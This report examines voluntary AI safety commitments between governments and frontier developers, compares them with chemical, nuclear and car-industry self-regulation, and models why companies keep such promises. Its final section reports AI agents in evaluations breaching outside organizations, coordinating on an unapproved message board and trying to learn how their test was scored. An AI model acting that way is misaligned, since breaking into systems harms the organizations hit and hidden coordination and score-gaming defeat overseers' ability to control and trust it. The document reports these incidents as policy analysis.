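# Voluntary AI safety commitments negotiated between governments and AI companies, and their legitimacy

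## What is a voluntary AI safety commitment, and how does it differ from a law or a treaty?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a promise that an AI company makes publicly, either to a government or to the public, with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it. Companies have promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish their findings and protect the models from theft. The first major set dates from July 2023, when seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House. Much of the oversight of the most capable AI systems has since relied on such promises.

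A law is written by a legislature and binds a company whether or not the company agrees, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds the governments that ratify it. It usually applies to companies only once those governments make and enforce domestic rules.

Voluntary measures carry no penalties, and often no one monitors them (Wang, Huang et al., 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). A company can therefore decline to take part, sign and do nothing, carry out only part of what it promised, or act in ways that no outsider can verify. Wang and colleagues also see advantages in voluntary measures, because companies can try different ways of reaching the same goal and follow one set of practices across countries with different legal systems.

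### The parties and their vocabulary

This report refers to four kinds of party. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Executive governments are presidents, ministers and their departments, who can negotiate a pledge without a vote in the legislature. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models but usually cannot regulate them. Outside evaluators are private firms and nonprofits that test models or check a company's procedures. They depend on the company's cooperation. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the large developers can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

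A **frontier model** is a model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. In July 2023, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Newer models have long since surpassed all three, so a promise about "frontier models" covers different models from one year to the next.

An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The company Scale AI built it with the US safety institute and tested roughly 30 frontier models on it, which were generally about 50% accurate, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Red-teaming is a more open-ended kind of evaluation in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model behave harmfully. An evaluation by an outside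 party before a model's public release is usually called pre-deployment testing.

A **threshold** is a level of capability or risk at which a company says it will add safeguards, restrict release or stop. For example, a company might say that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a chemical weapon, it will not release the model until tests show that its safeguards block that help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an if-then relationship between a measurable sign of risk and a measurable standard for the safeguards.

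Companies set out their thresholds in a **safety framework**, a published policy on how they identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies with such a document in 2025.

The best-known **safety institute** is UK AISI, which the British government founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The latest name matches an executive order of September 29, 2026, in which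 President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The two institutes sometimes work together. In July 2026 they published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on NIST's website. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test measured whether a model, given a software vulnerability, could develop a complete working attack on it. CAISI also drafts guidance. In November 2026 it asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives users beyond what they already know. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's by the Associated Press's count.

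### One promise in five instruments

The same promise, such as "we will have outsiders test the model before release", can appear in documents with very different legal force.

A voluntary commitment can be **a company's own policy**, which the company writes and nobody else signs. The policy may promise an outside test for every major model, or only promise to consider one where appropriate. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use looser wording like this for significant actions, including pausing development. The company can also revise the policy later. If it releases a model without the promised test, customers, employees and officials may trust it less, but it has broken only its own rule.

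**A bilateral testing agreement.** A company and a safety institute negotiate the terms and both sign. In August 2024 the US institute signed one memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says each memorandum set up a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. This kind of commitment names a tester and sets a rough timetable, but it still has no legal force. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as non-binding.

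The institute announced similar agreements with three more developers in May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give evaluators versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, to show what the underlying model can do. The developer decides how to respond to a worrying result, since NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements". A company that withheld a model would strain its relations with the government but would not owe a fine.

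In a pledge by several companies, officials and companies agree on a single text, which the companies publicly sign. How much outside testing they have promised depends on the wording. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) committed its signatories to internal and external red-teaming of all major public releases "within scope". But the scope covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a new model that only equalled GPT-4 fell outside it.

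Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at a summit in South Korea in May 2024. They too affirmed external red-teaming. But under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

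The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the 2026 Accord), which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, moves further from the original sentence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes wording under which an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is an audit of the company's procedures, so on a literal reading a company could comply without giving any outsider a particular model before its release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

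A company that breaks a joint pledge faces no legal sanction, but it embarrasses itself in front of its competitors and a government, which may give it some reason to comply. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A breach is also embarrassing only if someone notices it. Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 commitments had no monitoring mechanism, and the Associated Press reported that, as of November 2026, the administration had not said how it would monitor the Accord.

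The European Union's AI Act is a law that places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice under the Act, which a company can sign to demonstrate compliance. Signing is optional, but a company that refuses must still satisfy the Act in some other way.

Signatories to the EU's code must give its AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. If that framework provides for outside testing before release, a company that skips the test may have to account for the omission under the Act. Calling a document a code does not give it this force. The G7 and Canada have both issued codes of conduct for AI developers, which Wang and colleagues class as voluntary.

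A statute applies to companies whether or not they agree to it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. If a company's framework says outsiders will test every frontier model before release, and the company releases one without that testing, it risks a fine, although Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If the framework never promised outside testing, this penalty would not apply to skipping it.

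A stricter statute would require the test itself. American car safety is closer to that model, because government researchers crash the cars, publish the data and set national standards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, there were reports in May 2026 that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make review of AI models mandatory before release. The Accord the White House announced in September was voluntary.

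States would write and sign a treaty, each promising the others to require outside testing of the developers on its territory, and a state that failed to do so would answer to its treaty partners. None of the instruments in the table below is a treaty. The nearest in form is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which 28 countries and the EU signed, but it is a political statement that creates no legal duties. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, is not seeking a treaty. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

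Legal force is a poor guide to how much a company has promised. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments agreed to outside red-teaming of every major release in scope, but faced no penalty for failing to do it. SB 53 does carry a penalty, but it enforces a document that the company writes itself.

### The main instruments, July 2023 to autumn 2026

The Seoul row gives the original signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

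| Date | Instrument | Parties | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | White House; Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Pledge by several companies |
| September 2023 | Second round of the same commitments | White House; Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Pledge by several companies |
| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct (Hiroshima code) | G7 governments, for AI developers | Voluntary code |
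| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Political declaration |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies; UK and South Korean governments as hosts | Pledge by several companies |
| July 2024 | Third round of the White House commitments | White House; Apple | Company joins existing pledge |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act (entry into force) | European Union | Statute |
| August 2024 | US testing agreements | US AI Safety Institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI | Bilateral agreements |
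| By late 2025 | Safety frameworks | Twelve developers, each on its own | Company policies |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission; developers that choose to sign | Code tied to a statute |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | State of California | Statute |
| May 2026 | Further US testing agreements | CAISI with Google DeepMind, with Microsoft and with xAI | Bilateral agreements |
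| September 2026 | The 2026 Accord | President Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Pledge by several companies |

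## Why negotiate instead of legislating, and why would a company keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

A government negotiates when it wants something sooner than a legislature can provide it, or something it has no legal power to demand. A company agrees when it expects to gain more from the promise than it loses, but that doesn't explain why it would later keep the promise. Economists and political scientists studied this problem in the chemical, nuclear power and car industries long before AI developers signed any commitments. Much of their answer concerns how likely a broken promise is to be discovered, and what happens to the company when it is.

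### What each side wants

The most obvious reason for governments to negotiate is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. The White House, by contrast, announced its first commitments in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The commitments were also a stopgap. Wang and colleagues note that, according to the text, companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

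Governments are also short of people who understand the technology. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill described this problem in several technically complex industries. Few people have the expertise, and the government often can't match what companies pay them. The US aviation regulator therefore relies on engineers who work for manufacturers such as Boeing to approve some of the technical data their employers submit. Negotiating with AI companies similarly lets officials draw on knowledge they lack. It also gives them access to unreleased models, which a safety institute without the statutory power to demand them can get only by agreement.

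Companies' motives are harder to establish, because a company that signs for tactical reasons will still say it signed on principle. Reputation is one likely motive. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of US chemical companies, King and Lenox point out that the public often judges an industry as a whole, so a few poor performers can bring regulation on every company in it. Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes have emerged in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

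A company may also want influence over later rules. The companies that wrote the first safety frameworks, for example, helped shape what California's SB 53 now enforces. Critics see a risk of regulatory capture in this.

Finally, a joint promise can set the same minimum standard for competitors. Outside testing takes time, and a developer that delays a release to complete it may lose customers to a rival that skips it. If both promise to test and keep that promise, testing puts neither at a disadvantage to the other.

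### Reputation as a club good

The starting point is the economist James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), which looked at goods that a group can share while excluding outsiders, such as a private swimming pool. Each new member lowers what the others pay for upkeep but makes the pool more crowded. At some size, the saving from one more member no longer outweighs the crowding.

Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* applies this idea to voluntary environmental programs. The good that members share is the program's reputation. It is nonrival, meaning one member's use of it leaves no less for the others, and excludable, meaning the program can withhold it from outsiders. A factory could cut its pollution without joining, but it would not get the credit that comes with the program's name.

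Prakash and Potoski studied ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a firm's effects on the environment, using evidence from about 3,700 US facilities. Facilities that joined complied better with government regulations. This is a success for a voluntary program, but the regulations already had legal force, and outside auditors certify facilities under the standard. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* accordingly treats such programs as complements to public regulation that build on existing laws, whereas many of the AI commitments have no such law to build on.

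A "green club" also differs from a swimming pool because it should benefit people outside it, for example through cleaner air. *Green Clubs* (Van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) describes a tension between the crowding that Buchanan wrote about and free riding, in which firms enjoy a public benefit without helping to provide it. AI pledges allow free riding too. If outside testing prevents a disaster, companies that never signed also benefit, partly because the public keeps trusting the industry.

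*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies free riding as one of three problems with self-regulation. The second is adverse selection, in which the firms with the most to hide may be the most eager to join. The third is moral hazard, in which a firm joins and then makes less effort than it promised because outsiders can't see the difference.

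### An illustrative calculation

This example uses illustrative numbers in arbitrary units to show when a company would keep its promise. Signing a pledge brings the company a benefit B of 12, and complying means a loss c of 10. If the company signs and then defaults, someone exposes it with probability p, and exposure means a loss L of 30.

| Choice | Payoff | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
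| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign and comply | B − c | 2 | 2 |
| Sign and default | B − pL | 6 | −3 |

A company does better by complying than by defaulting when B − c > B − pL. B cancels out, which leaves p > c/L. With these numbers, the company keeps its promise only if p, the chance of exposure, is above one third.

Because B cancels out, a more prestigious signing ceremony attracts more signatories without giving them any extra reason to comply. And if p is only 0.2, a company that never intends to comply still gains 6 by signing. The public can then learn very little from the list of signatories about which companies test their models.

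Audits work by raising p. If an auditor's visits raise it from 0.2 to 0.5, the payoff from defaulting falls from 6 to −3, even without a fine. Publishing test results can raise both p and L, because researchers can check them and customers learn about failures. Precise wording also raises p, because it is hard to catch a company breaking a vague promise. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the average signatory promised the White House. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and suggest that companies publicly report on their actions six months after signing.

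Making the promise stricter without improving the checks can drive away honest companies and keep those that plan to default. Suppose c rises from 10 to 13. An honest company now loses 1 by signing and complying, so it stays out, but a company that plans to default still gains 6 when p is 0.2. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, found a related tension in US Environmental Protection Agency programs, which had to attract members while upholding standards.

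A company can free ride, benefiting from the commitments without signing them. Suppose 8 of the 12 units of benefit come from greater public trust in the whole industry. A company that stays out still gains those 8 units, while one that signs and complies has a net gain of only 2. To attract honest signatories, a government would have to offer something that only signatories receive, such as early access to officials or an advantage in public contracts.

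The cost c also includes only what the company would not have done anyway. If a developer had already planned to hire outside testers, a promise to hire them has a c close to zero, and the developer will keep it at almost any p. Its compliance is welcome but doesn't show that the pledge changed its behavior.

### The threat of legislation

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf used the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for negotiations held while the state has the power to impose an outcome. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert applied the idea to voluntary agreements in Europe's paper and plastics industries. They found that the threat of legislation was an important reason for firms to regulate themselves.

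According to Vidovic and Khanna (2011), agencies in Japan and Europe can encourage firms to join voluntary programs by threatening stricter rules. Mexico offers a reward instead, since firms that are certified as clean can effectively delay inspections and possible fines.

In the example, the threat of legislation raises L. Suppose a strict law would cost the company 60, and being caught breaking its promise would make that law 25 percentage points more likely. This adds 15 to L, bringing it to 45. The company now complies if p is above about 0.22, down from about 0.33.

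But a law would also apply to companies that had kept their promises. Each company therefore considers only how much breaking its own promise would raise the risk of legislation. One scandal might be enough to move a legislature when six well-known companies have signed a pledge, but a lapse by one small firm in an industry of 1,500 probably wouldn't be.

A pledge can also weaken the threat of legislation that produced it. If signing persuades legislators that a law is unnecessary, the companies delay the law and then have less to fear from breaking the pledge. The threat is weaker still if the legislature is too divided to pass anything. The 2026 Accord followed reports of a possible US mandate, which fits the theory but doesn't prove that the companies signed because they feared one.

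### What the calculation leaves out

The example covers a single decision, but a frontier developer deals with the same officials for years. Suppose that a company that is exposed also loses the 2 units it would have earned from compliance in each of the next ten years. L then rises from 30 to 50, and the company complies if p is above one fifth.

Employees are likely to know about a skipped test before any outsider does, and an employee who reports it raises p. If hard-to-replace researchers resign over it, L rises too. Some managers may also sincerely worry about what an untested model could do. They would value the testing itself, which lowers its net cost, c. If c fell from 10 to 4, the promise would hold at any p above about 0.13.

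King and Lenox describe a more general argument that an industry can improve its members' conduct with very little formal enforcement. Executives can embarrass a lagging company in a private meeting of their peers. Members of an association may come to share its values, and they can learn cheaper or better methods from each other. The record of three earlier programs gives this argument mixed support.

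### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and the share with a favorable view dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

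Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to have certain procedures but let them choose their own targets. King and Lenox note that a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper or by redesigning its production. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the firm had to check it. One of the association's board members called its approach to members who fell short a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

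King and Lenox tested the program with the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which US factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect from its size and type of production.

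Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, but so were firms that polluted more than others in their sector, which is what adverse selection would produce. In the main analysis, members also improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that membership made firms worse. They were more confident that membership hadn't made firms improve faster. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

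A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found worse results. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and, after correcting statistically for the kinds of firm that chose to join, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the program.

The same two researchers found a much more favorable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%, though a different method gave a figure of only 0.66. The payoff example may explain the contrast with pollution. An explosion is hard to hide and can destroy the company's own plant, so p and L are high and the company recovers part of what it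 spends on prevention, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

The association eventually added third-party verification and a system for disciplining members. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox helped bring about these changes. He also cites later work in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), which used data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, found no significant effect on accidents after certification became mandatory in 2005.

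This result suggests that an audit makes a broken promise more likely to be exposed only if the auditor examines the promised conduct itself. Responsible Care certification examines a firm's management system, much as audits under the 2026 Accord would examine a company's procedures.

AI safety frameworks resemble the early version of Responsible Care because companies set many of their own targets and report on their own progress. Frontier developers are far fewer and more visible than chemical companies, so each would find it harder to hide poor performance. But researchers could discover that Responsible Care wasn't working because there was a public record of emissions from individual factories, and there is no equivalent record of the risks from AI models.

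### The nuclear operators' institute

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Rees (1994) drew on well over 100 interviews and found that safety had been appalling before the accident. He presented INPO as a powerful force for change. His title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the risk that a serious accident at one plant could ruin all the companies.

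INPO's members accepted far more scrutiny than the chemical companies did. Around the time of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Inspection teams usually had about 20 members, and every plant received a grade at a conference of the companies' chief executives, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The grades aren't public, but insurers take them into account, so a poor grade can cost a company money as well as embarrass it.

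According to slides by Wallace, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

INPO also had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's work, report that INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

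The best-known measure of the nuclear industry's improvement is the share of time its reactors ran, which rose from about 60% in the year after Three Mile Island to more than 90% three decades later (Claims Journal, 2010). This is weak evidence of INPO's effect on safety, because running time measures reliability more directly than accident risk, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

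INPO's members may have cooperated because safer plants shut down unexpectedly less often. An INPO executive cited in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Members therefore got back part of the cost of complying as revenue.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that it has few companies and a shortage of outside experts, and one disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation. The two industries differ more in their companies' incentives. King and Lenox note that regulation reduced competition between nuclear utilities, which made it easier for them to share lessons, whereas AI developers compete to release better models. There is also no US agency that licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors.

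New reactor companies may provide a closer comparison. An industry group that works well for established firms can struggle to recruit new ones. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Some said it was too early to join or that the model needed adapting to smaller reactors. A former NRC official told him that newcomers are more likely to regard INPO as red tape because they haven't yet seen the benefits.

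### European carmakers' promise on emissions

In 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers later made the same promise for 2009. The European Commission monitored progress and said it would consider legislation if the industry fell short.

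The industry did fall short. The average new car sold in the EU emitted about 186 grams per kilometer in 1995 and about 154 in 2008, roughly 70% of the way to the target. The Commission had announced in 2007 that it would propose a law. Regulation 443/2009 set a fleet average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. The regulation gave manufacturers individual targets and charged them for every gram above those targets on every car they sold.

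Average emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, then by almost 5 grams a year until 2015, when they reached about 120 grams. The law probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because fuel prices and national car taxes also changed, and the official figures came from laboratory tests that increasingly understated emissions on the road.

The weakness was in L rather than in the chance of exposure, since everyone could see that the carmakers had missed their target. The target applied to the association as a whole, so a manufacturer of heavy cars could leave the reductions to others without breaking any promise of its own. The threat of legislation was genuine but distant. The law arrived eleven years after the promise, and its first limits took effect three years after that. For a manufacturer that expected this delay, doing too little may have made commercial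 sense.

The Seoul commitments and the 2026 Accord avoid one of these problems because individual companies signed them, so a particular company can be blamed for a failure. But the carmakers' target was a single number that a laboratory could check, and AI companies have no agreed measure of that kind. A company can claim it had outside testing whether the testers had a week or three months. The EU could also bind every manufacturer that sold cars in its market, whereas no single legislature covers all frontier AI developers in every market where they operate. Delay matters even more for AI because developers replace their frontier models within months, so a law that took eleven years would arrive many model generations too late.

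## What did companies promise at the White House in 2023 and 2026?

In 2023, companies mainly promised the White House that they would test their models, protect them from theft and tell the public about them. The six companies that signed the 2026 Accord promised to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and report to a board committee. The Accord covers fewer subjects, but it deals with AI agents breaking into other organizations' computers, a problem that hardly came up in 2023. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human supervision.

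### The eight commitments of 2023

When President Biden announced the commitments on July 21, 2023, the first seven companies promised to:

1. Red-team new models, using both their own staff and outside experts. Testers would look for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, for a model's ability to copy itself, and for social harms such as bias.
2. Share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
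3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards.
5. Develop watermarks or similar methods that let people recognize AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on what significant new models can do, where they fail and how people should and shouldn't use them.
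7. Prioritize research on social risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but the commitment to "prioritize" research on bias doesn't specify any spending or staffing, so nobody could show that a company had broken it.

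Some of the promises also described what companies already did. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts to help test GPT-4 and published a summary of the results in March 2023, four months before it promised outside red-teaming. The promise to share information may have done more to change what companies did. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for exchanging safety practices, though they had probably planned it earlier.

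### Which models the promises covered

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Many of the September commitments resembled those in the first agreement, as The Verge Today's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted, but the scope clause changed in an important way.

The July promises on testing, model weights, rewards for finding flaws, watermarks and public reports applied only to models that surpassed the "current industry frontier", meaning GPT-4 and its rivals.

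That standard made sense for OpenAI and Google, which were trying to build the world's most powerful model. But September signatories such as Adobe, Salesforce and Cohere could have released new models for years without surpassing GPT-4, and the commitment would not have required them to test any of those models. The September clause therefore compared each company's new model with that company's previous best.

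Suppose the best model on the market scores 80 on some overall measure of capability, and a smaller company's best model scores 60. If the smaller company then releases a model that scores 75, the September wording covers it, but the July wording doesn't because the model is weaker than the market leader. Neither wording covers a cheap model that scores 55, even if far more people use it.

Neither clause makes clear what "current" means. If it refers to the date of signing, nearly every flagship model released by 2026 is covered, because GPT-4 is now easy to beat. If it refers to the date of each release, a July signatory owes outside testing only when its new model outperforms every competitor's. A company could choose the narrower reading without obviously breaking its commitment.

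### Who wrote the 2023 text

Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent company in May 2023, and the White House presented the finished commitments in July. Most of what happened in between is private. The parties didn't publish drafts, so outsiders can't tell which clauses came from officials and which from the companies.

The White House listed 20 governments it had consulted, including those of the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but did not report what they had asked for. Harris also met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders to discuss AI nine days before the announcement, but it is unclear whether they saw the text. The White House held no public comment period, which US agencies usually have to do before they issue a regulation.

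### The text of the 2026 Accord

The Accord fits on one page. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch that day.

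Each company promised four layers of controls and audits. To see how they should work together, suppose that a company's agent starts probing a hospital's network during training.

The company's internal controls have to monitor models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording reproduced by The Western Journal. An internal team checks whether the controls worked as intended and gets any faults fixed. An external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment of the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the people at each stage and has to make sure that the company fixes the problems they found.

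Every step takes place inside the company or under a contract with it. The hospital might never hear about the incident from anyone involved, because the Accord doesn't require companies to notify victims or the government. Several other things are missing from the text:

- **A penalty.** A company that ignores the Accord owes nothing and does not even lose its place on the list of signatories.
- **A deadline.** Under the text alone, a company that hired its auditor in 2029 could still claim to have complied.
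- **Publication of audits.** The auditor's findings go to the board committee. Customers and researchers have no right to see them.
- **Rules for choosing the auditor.** Each company picks its own, and the Accord has no test of independence. An auditor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to go easy on it. Congress faced the same problem in financial auditing, and after the Enron scandal it created a separate board to oversee the auditors of public companies.
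- **Power to stop a release.** The committee must see that the company fixes problems, but nobody gets explicit authority to hold back a model until that happens.

The Accord also does not define a frontier model. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the Accord refers to companies "training and deploying" such models. Few companies train them but many deploy them, and it is uncertain whether any of the deployers will adopt the Accord.

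Crowell & Moring also sees a legal risk in the signatories' promise to meet regularly and agree on standards. Competitors who make decisions together can violate antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. The companies may therefore avoid discussing the most burdensome safety measures, such as delaying a release until a rival has run the same tests.

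### From the July attack to the September lunch

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

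Anthropic also disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI acknowledged first that its agents had tried to access an Australian government site, and later that they had reached the websites of three US federal agencies. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* gives this sequence and adds that on September 28, the day before the White House lunch, OpenAI dropped the release of its newest model because the model had failed internal safety tests.

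By then some executives were asking for a slowdown. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging companies to increase AI's capabilities more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump replied two days later that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Within the industry, Huang and Zuckerberg also played down the danger of runaway AI, and they stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reported.

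Congress was considering laws that would have gone much further than the Accord. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four cosponsors in July, would have the government license independent organizations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend development work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

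None of these bills was close to passing. The House was about to leave for a recess that would last until after the November elections. On September 16, Senator John Kennedy tried to speed through a bill requiring developers to install an emergency off switch, but Senator Rand Paul objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). On the morning of the lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections.

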